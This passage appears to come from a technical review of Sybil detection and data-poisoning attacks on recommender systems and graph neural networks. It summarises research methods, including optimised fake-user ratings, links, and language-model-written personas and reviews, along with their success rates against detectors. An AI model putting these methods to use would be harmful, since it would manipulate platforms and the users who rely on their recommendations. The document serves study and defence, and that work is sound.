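Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, so the prior odds of an account being fake are 1 to 19. A new account first approaches Ben, who accepts everyone and whom fakes choose three times as often as real people do. Choosing Ben multiplies the odds by 3. The account then approaches Dev, whom both groups choose equally often, and who accepts 80% of real people but only 10% of fakes. If Dev refuses, the odds rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and the probability that the account is fake reaches 42%. If Dev accepts,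 the probability falls to 2%.

Ben's acceptance changes nothing because he accepts everyone. This removes a weakness of SybilRank, in which a fake account can gain trust from any real person who accepts everyone.

Breuer and colleagues trained SybilEdge on three months of Facebook data and tested it on people who joined in the following week. Among accounts that had sent more than 15 friend requests, it gave a random fake a higher score than a random real account 91% of the time. Using only the responses to those requests, it did so 80% of the time, so knowing whom each account had contacted helped substantially. In a separate test on one country with about a million users, the best older method never exceeded 77%. SybilRank tended to rate the busiest new fakes as more genuine than real people with few friends.

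The test treated labels from Facebook's other classifiers as correct, and those labels were based on a longer period of account activity. It therefore measures how early SybilEdge can match those labels, and any fakes that the other classifiers missed count as real. The test was also offline, so attackers had no chance to respond.

SybilEdge still has to wait for people to answer friend requests, whereas a successor called PreAttacK uses requests that nobody has answered yet, including those the new account receives. *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (Breuer, Tingley and colleagues, 2023) reports that PreAttacK reached about 90% on the same measure after 20 requests sent and received. Among new fakes that eventually befriended a real person, the median was 16 requests sent before the first such friendship, and 29 sent or received in all. PreAttacK could therefore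 flag a typical fake before the account had any real friends. The figure of 16 also suggests that ordinary fakes find it harder to befriend real people on Facebook than the researchers' socialbots did in 2011.

### Features of the wider neighbourhood

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes DEC, the system Facebook built to find abusive accounts that get past its earlier checks. These include hijacked accounts of real people as well as fake accounts.

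Each of the more than 20,000 features DEC computes for an account summarizes the people, groups, devices and internet addresses connected to it, usually up to two steps away. One feature might be the average age of a user's friends' accounts. An attacker can easily change how many friend requests a fake account sends, but can't control how many its real friends send.

Xu and colleagues left out features of the account itself for a second reason. An early spam detector came to rely so heavily on whether someone had posted a web link that it flagged almost everyone who had.

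DEC learns in two stages. First, a neural network trains on tens of millions of rough labels, from sources such as user reports and simple rules, and condenses the features into a short list of numbers. A second model then learns from 240,000 accounts that people labelled by hand. In a test on accounts that had passed earlier checks, DEC found half of the abusive ones at a precision of 95%. A model that used only each account's own behaviour couldn't reach that precision.

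Half the accounts in that test were abusive, so its precision is a poor guide to DEC's precision on a network where few are. The results from live use are more convincing. Over a month, reviewers checked random samples of the accounts DEC had flagged, and the share that were abusive never fell below 97%. Abusive accounts made up 3.8% of active accounts in that period. Xu and colleagues estimate that the share would have been 5.2% without DEC, which would mean DEC reduced it by 27%. They got this estimate by adding back the accounts DEC removed, so it is too high if other systems would have caught some of them anyway, and too low if the removals discouraged attackers from making more.

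SybilEdge counts refused requests as evidence, but DEC leaves out both refused and unanswered requests. Xu and colleagues mention this when they discuss an attacker who tries to get an innocent person suspended by surrounding them with fake accounts. Since DEC counts only accepted links, the victim would have to accept several of the fakes to be at risk.

An attacker might also surround a fake with other fakes to control its neighbourhood. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026), which presents a newer detector, includes a version of this attack with 50 decoys that closely resemble legitimate accounts and are all linked to one another. Xu and colleagues argue that a cluster of fakes would either stand apart from the rest of the network, which is itself suspicious, or have links to real people whose data the attacker can't control. They saw no sign that attackers had adapted to DEC, but they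 measured this over only one month. DEC is also weaker on accounts with few connections or little activity. Later bot detectors use graph neural networks, which learn from data how to summarise an account's neighbours.

### Testing who refuses

In *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) propose that a platform test a limited number of users by sending them friend requests from dummy accounts. It would call those who refuse "resistant". If a user named Dev is real and resistant, anyone Dev has accepted must be real too. If one of those people is also resistant, the platform can conclude that anyone that person has accepted is real.

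The researchers added simulated fakes to real network data and made a quarter of the real users non-resistant. On the Facebook data, clearing users this way before running three existing detectors improved all three. Giving less weight to links with non-resistant users helped only sometimes.

The simulation assumes that each person accepts either every fake or none. People accepted the Facebook socialbots far more often when they had friends in common, so someone who refuses a dummy account with no mutual friends may well accept a fake that has several. One such mistake would let a fake pass as real, and possibly its contacts too. The platform would also have to deceive its own users to run the test.

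Other recent systems spread trust from seeds over links that are harder to obtain than a friendship. TrustGraph, described in *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (2025), helps an online community decide whose opinion counts when it awards grants. It started with three trusted people and lets trust travel at most three steps along members' endorsements of each other. Newcomers who don't know any members can submit credentials for review. TraceRank, from *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025), ranks online services by who has paid them, giving more weight to large, recent payments from reputable accounts. Fakes with no reputation gain nothing by paying one another, so an attacker first has to get money from a reputable account.

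## Fake users injected into a random-walk recommender

SybilRank finds fake accounts by following friendships at random. Some recommenders similarly choose products by following ratings at random, and anyone who can open accounts can add ratings. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) is the first systematic study of how fake users can exploit this. According to the paper, eBay and Huawei's app store have used such recommenders.

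Researchers have studied attacks through ratings since at least 2004, often under the name "shilling". In early versions, each fake user gave the top rating to the item the attacker wanted to promote and ordinary-looking ratings to some other items, often chosen at random. Fang and colleagues instead calculated which other items the fake users should rate to have the most effect on a random-walk recommender.

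### A random walk over ratings

To find items for a user, the recommender starts a walk at that user's node in the graph of users, items and ratings. At each step the walk jumps back to the user with probability α, called the restart probability. Otherwise it moves to a neighbouring node, and a higher rating makes a move along that edge more likely. In the long run, the share of time the walk spends on each node settles down to values that satisfy

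p = (1 − α) Q p + α e

Here p lists the share of time the walk spends on each node, Q holds the probabilities of moving between neighbours, and e is 1 for the starting user and 0 for every other node. The system ranks the items the user hasn't rated by their shares and recommends the top ones. The restarts keep the walk close to the user, so the results depend on that user's tastes as well as on general popularity.

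Suppose Ana has rated only item A, Ben has rated A and B, and Chloe has rated A and C, all with the same number of stars. A walk starting at Ana goes first to A, then to Ana, Ben or Chloe with probability 1/3 each. From Ben it moves to B half the time, and from Chloe it moves to C half the time. After three steps, the walk is therefore at B with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and at C with the same probability.

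A fake user, Finn, now rates A and a new item, T. A then has four raters, so B, C and T get 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 each. If a second fake user, Gina, also rates A and T, A has five raters and the walk can reach T through either fake. T then gets 2/10, while B and C get 1/10 each, so T goes to the top of Ana's list. With restarts at α = 0.3, the value Fang and colleagues used, the long-run shares are 4.2% for T and 2.1% each for B and C.

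Unlike fake accounts that send friend requests on Tuenti or Facebook, Finn and Gina did not need anyone's consent, because anyone can rate an item that Ana has rated.

### Choosing what the fakes rate

The attacker tries to maximize the target item's hit ratio, the share of real users whose recommendation lists include it. Fang and colleagues allow the attacker at most *m* fake users, each of whom rates the target and at most *n* other items, called filler items. These limits reflect the cost of running accounts and the risk that an account with thousands of ratings would stand out.

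Finding the best possible attack would take far too long. In a catalogue of 1,682 films, there are about 5 × 10²⁵ ways to choose ten filler items for a single fake user, even before choosing the ratings. The hit ratio is also a poor guide for a search, because moving the target from 500th place to 11th doesn't change it if people see only ten items.

Fang and colleagues therefore add the fakes one at a time and let ratings take fractional values during the search. They also replace the hit ratio with a penalty that changes smoothly. For each user, it is

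penalty = Σ g( p(i) − p(t) ), where g(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/b))

The sum runs over the items *i* on the user's current list, and *t* is the target. With the paper's setting of b = 0.01, an item whose share is 0.02 above the target's adds about 0.88 to the penalty, and one 0.02 below it adds about 0.12. The penalty falls as the target climbs, so the search can use it to check whether a small change helps. This method may not find the best attack, and a better one with the same number of fake users could reach higher hit ratios.

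### What the fakes achieved

The researchers used two public datasets. The MovieLens dataset has 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, and the Amazon dataset has 48,843 ratings of 10,843 videos by 5,073 people. The recommender showed each person ten items. The table gives the average hit ratio for ten randomly chosen targets.

| Dataset | Fakes, as a share of real users | No attack | Random filler items | Fang and colleagues' attack |
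|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 1% | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| Films | 5% | 0.22% | 0.52% | 1.68% |
| Videos | 1% | 0.19% | 3.77% | 6.25% |
| Videos | 5% | 0.19% | 26.92% | 29.66% |

The video recommender was much easier to manipulate than the film recommender. The average video had fewer than five ratings, and 51 fakes (1% of users) could give a target ten times that many. On the film dataset, 1% of users was only nine fakes, and the average film had about 60 ratings. Most of the effect on the video dataset came from simply adding fakes, and choosing their ratings carefully added relatively little, especially when there were many fakes.

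Fang and colleagues also report that 1% fake users raised the hit ratio of unpopular videos by a factor of about 580. The factor is so large because the hit ratio started near zero. Out of 5,073 people's recommendation lists, an unpopular video appeared on an average of about 0.5 without the fake users and about 290 with them.

Adding more filler items lowered the hit ratio on the film dataset, while on the video dataset it rose and fluctuated. The researchers had no theoretical explanation, but Ana's example suggests a trade-off. Each extra item that Finn rates creates paths to him from more users, but it also makes the walk less likely to go from Finn to T. If Finn rated eight more items, the probability of reaching T from Ana in three steps would fall from 1/8 to 1/40.

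### When the attacker knows less

These results assume that the attacker knows everyone's ratings, the recommendation method and its restart probability. Attackers can rarely learn this much about a real system, as Zhao and colleagues note in their survey, but such a "white-box" attack is useful for studying the worst case.

When the attacker assumed a restart probability of 0.3 and the system used a different value, the hit ratio fell but stayed well above that of older attacks. Fang and colleagues then tested the same fake users against matrix factorisation, which the attack wasn't designed for. On the film dataset, 1% fake users raised the hit ratio only from 1.04% to 1.24%. On the video dataset, they raised it from 0.01% to 41.6%, far higher than on the random-walk recommender. But fake users with random filler items reached 41.4%, so choosing the ratings carefully added almost nothing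 when the recommender was different.

### Detecting odd rating patterns

Fang and colleagues next tried to detect the fakes from their ratings. Their detector used features such as how far a user's ratings were from each item's average and the gap between the user's top-rated items and the rest. They trained it on 150 real users and 150 fakes from the same attack, then removed every account it flagged.

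On the video dataset, the detector reduced the hit ratio from 6.3% to 2.0% with 1% fakes, and from 29.7% to 17.9% with 5% fakes. It missed 22% of the fakes in the smaller attack and half in the larger one. It also flagged 7% of real users. In the smaller attack, it flagged about 370 real people and 40 fakes, so about one flag in ten was correct. The real people it removed would lose personalised recommendations, although the company could show them popular items instead.

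The detector had an advantage because it was trained on examples of the same attack and the attacker did not try to evade it. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) warns that attackers can adapt their fake users' ratings to defeat such detectors.

Fang and colleagues left tests on live platforms to future work. Their study and the later attack experiments in this section are offline. Researchers add invented users to a public dataset, run a recommender on it and count how often the target item appears in users' recommendations. This count doesn't show whether people would click on the item, buy it or complain about it. The experiments also leave out the checks that companies make when people open accounts. X's public data on how users rate corrections to posts give a more direct view of a rating system in use.

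How many fakes an attacker would need on a large platform is unclear. One percent of users was nine accounts in the film dataset but would be 1.9 million on VK. But Finn and Gina only had to outnumber the few people who linked A to each competing item, so an attacker targeting a small audience might need far fewer fakes than 1% of all users.

### Giving suspicious users less weight

A recommender can also keep suspicious accounts but give their ratings less weight. Suppose the walk in Ana's example is half as likely to move from A to a new account as to an established one. With Finn and Gina as the only new accounts, T gets 1/8, the same as B and C. The attacker could restore T's two-to-one lead by adding two more fakes. Halving the weight of new accounts doubles the number of fakes the attacker needs, which may make an attack too expensive but doesn't rule it out. It also reduces real newcomers'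 influence on what others see.

GraphRfi, a recommender based on a graph neural network, applies this idea more selectively. It estimates the probability that each user is real and multiplies that user's rating errors by this probability during training, so suspected fakes have less influence on the model. GraphRfi learns to recognise fakes from labelled examples, and *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) found that when some fakes are labelled "normal", the model learns to give them a high probability of being real.

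Lai and colleagues built MetaC, an attack for someone who knows the ratings and the recommendation method. Even with few fake users, it promoted its target items despite the GraphRfi defence. Their own defence, PDR, treats the labels as uncertain and revises them during training. They report that PDR greatly weakened MetaC and still worked when the defender could reliably identify only 30% of the fakes beforehand. But they had developed MetaC by studying GraphRfi, and an attacker who studied PDR as closely might do better.

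Jia and colleagues propose a defence called PORE, which trains many recommenders, each on a small random group of users, and recommends the items that most of them choose. If 10 of 1,000 users are fake, a random group of 50 contains no fakes about 60% of the time, so most of the recommenders are unaffected. For a given number of fakes, Jia and colleagues can calculate how many of a person's usual recommendations are certain to stay on the list. They prove that this guarantee holds whatever ratings the fakes give, even if the attackers know the whole system and adapt to it.

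The guarantee is designed for attacks that make recommendations worse in general, and it gives less protection against attacks that promote a particular item. If it protects seven of ten recommendations, an attacker promoting one item needs only one of the other three places.

### When recommenders also use friendships

Some recommenders use social links as well as ratings, which gives fake users another way to influence people. Suppose the walk can also follow friendships, and Ana has accepted a friend request from Finn, who has rated only T. From Ana, the walk moves to A or to Finn with probability 1/2 each, and from Finn it continues to T half the time. It therefore reaches T with probability 1/4 after two steps, but reaches B with probability only 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12 after three. Finn no longer has to rate anything Ana has rated, but Ana must accept the friend request.

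*Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) studies fake users with both ratings and social links. Its attack, MultiAttack, is designed to make a recommender worse for all its users, as a company might want to do to a competitor's. The attacker can see the social network and how popular each item is, but not people's ratings or the recommendation model.

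In a first test with ten fake users, links that connected different communities harmed the recommendations more than random links or links within one community. Homophily can explain this, because a fake that connects two dissimilar communities mixes their tastes. On Ciao, a product-review site, links within a community even improved the recommendations. Fakes that chose obscure items did more harm than fakes that chose popular ones.

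MultiAttack uses three programs that learn by trial and error. One picks items, and the other two pick people from different communities. The attacker scores the programs using the recommendations that 50 "spy" accounts receive. The score is higher when the recommendations include more obscure items, because most people prefer popular ones.

The researchers measured recommendation quality with NDCG, a score that is higher when the items a person liked are nearer the top of the list. With fakes equal to 2% of users, MultiAttack reduced this score by 24% on Last.fm, a music site, and by 14% on Ciao. On Epinions, another product-review site, fakes equal to 0.5% of users reduced it by 21%. Fakes with random ratings and links reduced it by 6% on Last.fm, 1% on Ciao and 14% on Epinions.

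These figures are for a recommender that didn't retrain after the fake users joined. Against a recommender that did retrain, MultiAttack reduced the score by only 4% on Last.fm and 9% on Ciao. The two recommenders also had different designs, so retraining may not fully explain the gap. Still, the smaller figures are a better guide to the danger for companies that retrain regularly.

The value of well-chosen links also varied. On Last.fm, fakes with carefully chosen links and random items did about four-fifths as much damage as the full attack, but on Epinions they did less damage than completely random fakes. Nobody in these simulations could refuse a link. On Facebook, people were much more likely to accept a fake when they had friends in common, and a fake approaching a new community has few friends in common with its members. The most harmful links in the simulation might therefore be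 among the hardest to get on a real network.

Wang and colleagues tested MultiAttack against adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately disturbed data to make it harder to manipulate. The attack still made recommendations worse. They also tested it against a detector that looks for users with unusual links and behaviour. The detector found only 6% of MultiAttack's fakes, compared with 24% of fakes that linked to well-connected people. But it found just 4% of completely random fakes, so it seems to have been weak. MultiAttack also received no feedback from the detector, so it couldn't adapt.

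### Attacks that work on unfamiliar systems

An attacker who can't see a company's recommender can design fake users against a stand-in model, but they may be less effective on the real one. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* that an existing attack raised the hit ratio by 32% on the stand-in, but by only 16% to 22% on three other recommenders.

Their method, SharpAP, prepares for the difference. In each round it slightly alters the stand-in in the way that hurts the attack most, then improves the fakes against the altered version. In symbols, it chooses the fake data F to solve

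min over F of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( θ(F) + δ )

θ(F) is the set of parameters the stand-in learns from data that include the fakes, δ is a change to them no larger than ε, and L is high when the targets rank low. Xie and colleagues prove that this limits how poorly the attack can perform on an unknown model if that model's parameters are close to the stand-in's. Recommenders with different designs may not meet that condition, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

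In one experiment, the researchers added 1% fake users to a MovieLens dataset of about 6,000 people and counted how many real users had at least one of five target films in their top 20. On BPR, a common recommendation method that differed from the stand-in, the share was 2.9% without an attack, 3.3% with an existing attack and 4.3% with SharpAP added. On the same type of model as the stand-in, the figures were 6.1%, 7.4% and 7.8%. SharpAP helped most where the existing attack had transferred poorly. Even with SharpAP, the attack on BPR put a target film on the lists of only 14 more users per thousand. Obscure films were even harder to promote.

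Xie and colleagues also tested three defences, one that removes suspected fakes and two that train the recommender to resist manipulation. On BPR, these reduced the share of people with a target in their top ten from 1.81% to between 1.46% and 1.62%, still above the 1.25% that the older attack reached with no defence. The researchers didn't adapt their fakes to evade the defences, so the results may overstate how well the defences work.

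SharpAP can also target one group of users. When Xie and colleagues used it to promote popular films to women but not to men, the difference between the two groups' hit ratios rose from 2.7 to 5.4 percentage points on one recommender.

### Attacks on fairness

Fake users can also make a recommender serve one group worse than another. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, measure unfairness as the difference in average recommendation quality between men and women. Their attack chooses which items each fake user rates and the gender listed on its account. Some recommenders use listed gender to make their results fairer, so an attacker can exploit it to make those results less fair.

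One such recommender adds a penalty during training when its errors for men and women differ. On a Last.fm dataset, this reduced the gap in recommendation quality between men and women from 2.31 to 0.93 points on a 100-point scale. Wang and Ge's fake users then widened the gap to 2.49, close to the 2.61 they produced on the ordinary version. The average score fell from 14.1 to 11.6 for women and from 15.0 to 14.1 for men. Wang and Ge had prepared for this safeguard by developing the attack on a stand-in model with the same kind of fairness training.

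That dataset had only 587 people, and the 60 fakes equalled a tenth of them. On MovieLens, with fakes equal to 3% of users, the changes were much smaller. The largest was from 0.08 to 0.23 points, on an ordinary recommender. Wang and Ge also report that their attack increased one measure of unfairness by an average of 1,260% on recommenders with fairness training. That average is misleading because some of the gaps started almost at zero, including one at 0.05 points.

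### Newer recommenders

The attack in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) needs even less access, because it learns only from the recommendations that its own fake accounts receive. *AlignPoison* (2026) extends poisoning to generative recommenders, which generate suggestions from a person's history much as a language model generates text. The attack uses fake histories to link a popular item to the target item, so that the recommender suggests the target to people who have interacted with the popular item.

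Other recommenders also use the text of reviews. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), fake users with only numerical ratings are poorly suited to attacking these systems, so attackers have a reason to generate text as well.

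## Fake users with written profiles

When a recommender uses text, an attacker can choose a fake user's words as well as its links and ratings. These systems often work on a text-attributed graph, in which every node has text, such as an account's biography, a product's description or a paper's abstract. A graph neural network (GNN) mixes each node's embedding with those of its neighbours, so a fake account's words can change how the system classifies the real users linked to it.

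### How a biography affects its neighbours

Suppose a system sorts people into runners and cooks by averaging the embeddings of their friends' biographies. Each embedding has two numbers, the first for running and the second for cooking. Ana has two friends, Ben with (0.8, 0.2) and Chloe with (0.6, 0.4). Their average is (0.7, 0.3), so the system classes Ana as a runner.

Finn, a fake account whose biography is entirely about cooking, has the embedding (0, 1). If Ana accepts Finn's friend request, the average becomes

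( (0.8 + 0.6 + 0) / 3, (0.2 + 0.4 + 1) / 3 ) = (0.47, 0.53)

and the system classes Ana as a cook. If Finn's biography had the same embedding as Ben's, the average would be (0.73, 0.27) and Ana would still be a runner.

In general, if a person has d friends whose embeddings average m, a new friend with embedding x moves that average by

(x − m) / (d + 1)

Finn moves Ana's running score by (0 − 0.7)/3 = −0.23. If Ana had 20 friends with the same average, Finn would move it by only −0.03. The formula also shows that an account changes someone's average only if it is linked to them and its words score differently from that average.

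### Choosing words and links together

*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) presents an attack on GNNs that process text with a language model. The attacker can add new nodes but can't change existing ones, much as anyone can open an account but can't edit other people's. The attacker can see only the model's outputs. The new nodes join the graph before the model is trained, so this is a poisoning attack, intended to make the model less accurate across the whole graph.

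For each new node, the attack tries many combinations of links and topic. It gives each combination the score

α × (average change in the model's confidence about nodes within two steps) + β × (the new node's PageRank)

where α and β set the balance between disturbing the neighbourhood and being well connected. The attack keeps the combinations with the highest scores, mixes them with one another, changes some at random and repeats the process. It doesn't write any text. Each new node gets the embedding of an existing node on the chosen topic, which helps it blend in.

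Ma and colleagues tested GraphTextAck on five datasets, none of which was a social network. The model under attack had to predict the topic of a research paper or Wikipedia article, or the category of a product. They attacked One For All, a general-purpose graph model that uses a language model's embeddings, and a second model that feeds such embeddings into a standard GNN. They compared GraphTextAck with twelve older attacks, of which three alter existing text, one alters existing links and eight add nodes. The table gives One For All's accuracy.

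| Dataset | No attack | GraphTextAck, 1% new nodes | GraphTextAck, 5% new nodes | Best older attack, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 81.0% | 74.0% | 62.0% | 62.6% |
| PubMed (papers) | 71.7% | 60.8% | 42.1% | 43.1% |
| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 76.3% | 71.7% | 61.4% | 61.0% |
| OGBN (papers) | 75.4% | 72.0% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| OGBN (products) | 83.5% | 79.0% | 69.1% | 69.5% |

Adding 5% new nodes lowered accuracy by 9 to 30 percentage points. The largest drop, on PubMed, left accuracy not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three topics. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 76.2% as One For All's accuracy on PubMed before any attack.

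GraphTextAck's lead over older attacks was much smaller. With 5% new nodes, it did the most damage in seven of the ten combinations of dataset and model, but never by more than about one percentage point. Its clearer advantages are that it ran faster on average and, unlike most of the strongest older attacks, didn't need a stand-in model.

### How much the words contribute

Before building GraphTextAck, Ma and colleagues tested attacks that changed only text or only links. The text attacks, which slightly reworded the text of existing nodes, lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points in 24 of 30 tests and by 8.1 points at most. Random changes to links had comparable effects only when they altered more than 10% of the links. An attack with inside knowledge of the model needed to change fewer links. On Cora, it reduced One For All's accuracy from 81.0% to 74.8% by changing 5% of the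 links, while adding 10% more links at random reduced it to 76.3%.

Ma and colleagues take this as a reason to attack text and links together. But the text attacks were designed to make changes that people would hardly notice, so they are a weak test of what entirely different text could do. The paper also proves that a combined attack does more damage, but the proof is less informative than it sounds because it assumes that changes to text and links reinforce each other. Finn's example makes this assumption plausible for a GNN, but neither the example nor the proof shows how large the effect is.

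The experiments don't settle the question either. Ma and colleagues removed four parts of their search in turn, but the choice of topic wasn't one of them. The nearest comparison is with Nettack, an older attack that they adapted to copy existing nodes and choose only the links. With 5% new nodes, Nettack reduced One For All's accuracy on Cora to 62.6%, and GraphTextAck reduced it to 62.0%. Nettack had the help of a stand-in model, so the two attacks weren't tested on equal terms. Still, the result suggests that well-chosen links caused most of the drop in accuracy.

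### Text written for the attack

In *Navigating the Black Box*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new text for each injected node. They used two graphs of Amazon products, one of history books and one of fitness goods, with links between products that people often bought or viewed together. They tried to make a GNN put a particular product in the wrong category by adding 5, 10 or 20 invented products per target, each with a single link. The invented products' titles and descriptions fitted the shop's range but differed from those of the target and its most important neighbour.

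The researchers also tested EGNNGuard, a GNN designed to resist links between obviously dissimilar nodes. The table gives the share of targeted products that each model misclassified after the attack. Both models had classified all of these products correctly before it.

| Products | New nodes per target | Ordinary GNN | EGNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness goods | 5 | 73% | 79% |
| Fitness goods | 20 | 91% | 94% |
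| History books | 5 | 25% | 33% |
| History books | 20 | 36% | 51% |

The defence didn't help at all against this attack, but it did help against an older one that sets embeddings directly instead of writing text. With five new nodes per target, the older attack succeeded on 40% of the history books against the ordinary GNN, but on only 17% against EGNNGuard.

Lyu and colleagues studied EGNNGuard while designing their attack, so the attack may be unusually good at getting past that defence. But text that a language model wrote with no guidance beyond subject and length also fooled EGNNGuard more often than it fooled the ordinary GNN in every test. Natural-sounding text on the right subject therefore seems to be a general problem for defences that look for odd pairs of neighbours. Further guidance made a large difference for fitness goods, where unguided text fooled the ordinary GNN only 33%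 of the time with five new nodes. For history books it made little difference against the ordinary GNN, but with 20 new nodes it raised the share that EGNNGuard misclassified from 43% to 51%.

The test conditions also favoured the attack. The average fitness product had at most about eight links, so 20 newcomers would outnumber its real neighbours, and links to a product need no approval. When the researchers allowed links only to a target's neighbours, ten new nodes fooled the ordinary GNN on 44% of fitness products instead of 86%, and on 20% of history books instead of 33%. An attacker on a friendship network would face a similar limit whenever the target refused a request, and would still need the target's friends to accept.

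### Whether better reading makes a system safer

Language models may also make a GNN harder to poison. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) combined eight ways of producing embeddings with three types of GNN, then trained the 24 resulting models on data with altered links or text. These models lost much less accuracy than one that used an older, simpler way of turning text into numbers. The advantage was clearest when the attacker altered a lot of the data. It didn't seem to come from the answers being in the language models' training data, which the researchers checked with a set of papers released after many of those models.

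This is good evidence that a system that reads text should read it well. It doesn't show that reading text is safer than ignoring it, because the comparison included only systems that read text. The researchers also found that altering text and links together did more damage than altering either alone, which supports the reasoning behind GraphTextAck. They then used the language models' embeddings to clean the altered graph, which restored much of the lost accuracy and sometimes raised it above the level on unaltered data. But the attacks in this study changed existing nodes, so it is unclear how well this defence would work against new accounts with plausible text.

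Whether fake links or fake text does more damage depends on which part of the system makes the final prediction. *ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on graphs that the models hadn't been trained on. When a GNN made the prediction, changes to links reduced accuracy by an average of 18% of its original value, and rewritten text reduced it by 8%. When a language model made the prediction, changes to links reduced accuracy by about 3%, and rewritten text reduced it by about 20%. A platform that replaced its GNN with a language model might therefore become harder to manipulate through fake friendships but easier through fake biographies. Existing defences didn't consistently help any of these models, and sometimes made them less accurate when there was no attack.

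### Shoppers with invented personalities

*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses written profiles to attack recommenders directly. A language model invents a personality for each fake user, with an age, a job, tastes and shopping habits that would make the target product appealing. It then chooses other products that such a person might buy, and rates and reviews them. The reviews mention features that those products share with the target, so that a recommender that uses review text will connect them. The attacker needs no access to real users' ratings.

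The researchers tested this on three Amazon datasets and four recommenders, with fake users equal to 5% of real ones. The attack had a higher hit ratio than every older attack in 10 of 12 tests, but some of the gains were very small. On one recommender that uses reviews, 172 fake users got the target book into the top ten for 1.12% of the dataset's 3,441 people (about 39), compared with 0.74% (about 25) for the best older attack. People who had rated few products were easier to influence.

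The invented personalities made the attack more effective, even though the recommender never saw them. When Gu and colleagues gave the fake users random personalities instead, the hit ratio fell from 1.12% to 0.78%. It fell to 0.72% when they left out the written reviews. A coherent personality seems to help by making a fake user's purchases and reviews fit together.

Two existing detectors, which looked only at ratings, did worse against these fake users than against those from any older attack in the comparison. The researchers didn't test whether a detector could identify the fake users from their reviews, which may contain the most evidence that a language model was used.

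*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* reports far larger effects. Its attack, RAGAN, adapts the rating patterns of real users and has a language model write matching reviews in varied styles. One test used DeepCoNN, a recommender that uses review text, and a dataset of musical instruments with 1,429 users. Without an attack, the target item appeared in nobody's top ten. Adding fake users equal to 0.5% of real ones, or about seven accounts, put it in the top ten for 33% of users with RAGAN and 12% with an older attack whose reviews came from a weaker language model. With 3% fake users, the figures were 56% and 40%.

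The gap between 1% and 56% is too large for better writing to explain. The two studies used different recommenders and datasets, and RAGAN's attacker could see real users' ratings. A company would therefore learn almost nothing about its own risk by averaging the two results.

RAGAN also did better than older attacks on LightGCN, a graph-based recommender that uses ratings alone. With 3% fake users, RAGAN reached 26% of people in the musical-instruments dataset, against 19% for the best older attack. Since LightGCN doesn't use reviews, the improvement must have come from the fake ratings, which RAGAN tunes using a stand-in recommender that does take reviews into account.

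The evidence that RAGAN's fake users are hard to detect is weak, because the researchers ran no independent detector. They showed that the reviews read more like natural language than the older attack's, and that the fake users overlapped with real ones on a chart. But the chart came from a detector that RAGAN was trained to fool.

### Age, gender and occupation

Some recommenders use personal details instead of free text. In *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, Wang and Du (2025) gave fake users the age, gender and occupation of real users and generated ratings to match. They used two competing neural networks rather than a language model. One produced ratings and the other was trained to distinguish them from real ones.

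Researchers added 50 fake users to a MovieLens dataset of 943 people. Before the attack, none of the five target films appeared in anyone's top five recommendations. The attack worked best on one film, which its two main versions put in the top five for 57% and 52% of people. Variants that needed less computation reached 60% and 61%, while an older design reached 30%. All of these gave the fake users the same personal details, so the improvement over the older design came from more effective ratings.

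One detector found 18% of the fake users in both main versions, and 84% of the accounts it flagged were real people. The other scored users by how unusual they looked. It scored a random fake user above a random real one 30% of the time in the first version and 26% in the second. Guessing would give 50%, so the fake users looked more ordinary than real people. A platform that noticed this could reverse the scores and rank such pairs correctly 70% to 74% of the time, at least until the attacker adapted.

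The attack depended heavily on how the recommender used personal details. On another recommender, it reached 13% of people in one version but only 0.5% in a second, where those details influenced predictions more directly. When Wang and Du removed the details and tested the same fake users on recommenders that use only ratings, the attack didn't work.

### From product labels to follow suggestions

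No published experiment appears to have tested whether invented biographies can influence a live recommender that suggests accounts to follow. Such a test would give groups of fake accounts the same links and activity but different biographies, then compare which users the platform suggested each group to.

The closest evidence comes from an Instagram graph in *ZeroGAR*, with 11,339 users, their profile text and 72,005 links. The models had to sort users into two classes. Even without an attack, nine of the 13 models were right less than half the time, so it would mean little if an attack made them worse. The best model's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0% after a language model rewrote the profiles of 40% of the test users. That is a small effect, and the owner of a fake account can't rewrite other people's profiles. Zhang and colleagues also added fake users with generated text to this graph,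 but they again measured how well models classified users, not whom a platform would recommend.

Ma, Wang and Yan argue that results on classification carry over to other tasks because GNNs combine neighbours' embeddings in the same way for all of them. That is a fair reason to expect some effect on recommendations, but it gives little basis for estimating the effect's size. GraphTextAck succeeds whenever a model makes more mistakes of any kind, whereas someone promoting an account needs it to appear on the right people's lists.

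GraphTextAck would also be hard to carry out on a live network. For every node it adds, it tries up to 30 combinations in each of up to 50 rounds, or as many as 1,500 trials. Each trial is a quick calculation in an experiment, but on a real platform the attacker would have to open an account, get people to accept its links and wait for the system to update. The attacker also needs to know the model's confidence about each nearby node, and a follow recommender normally shows only a list of names.

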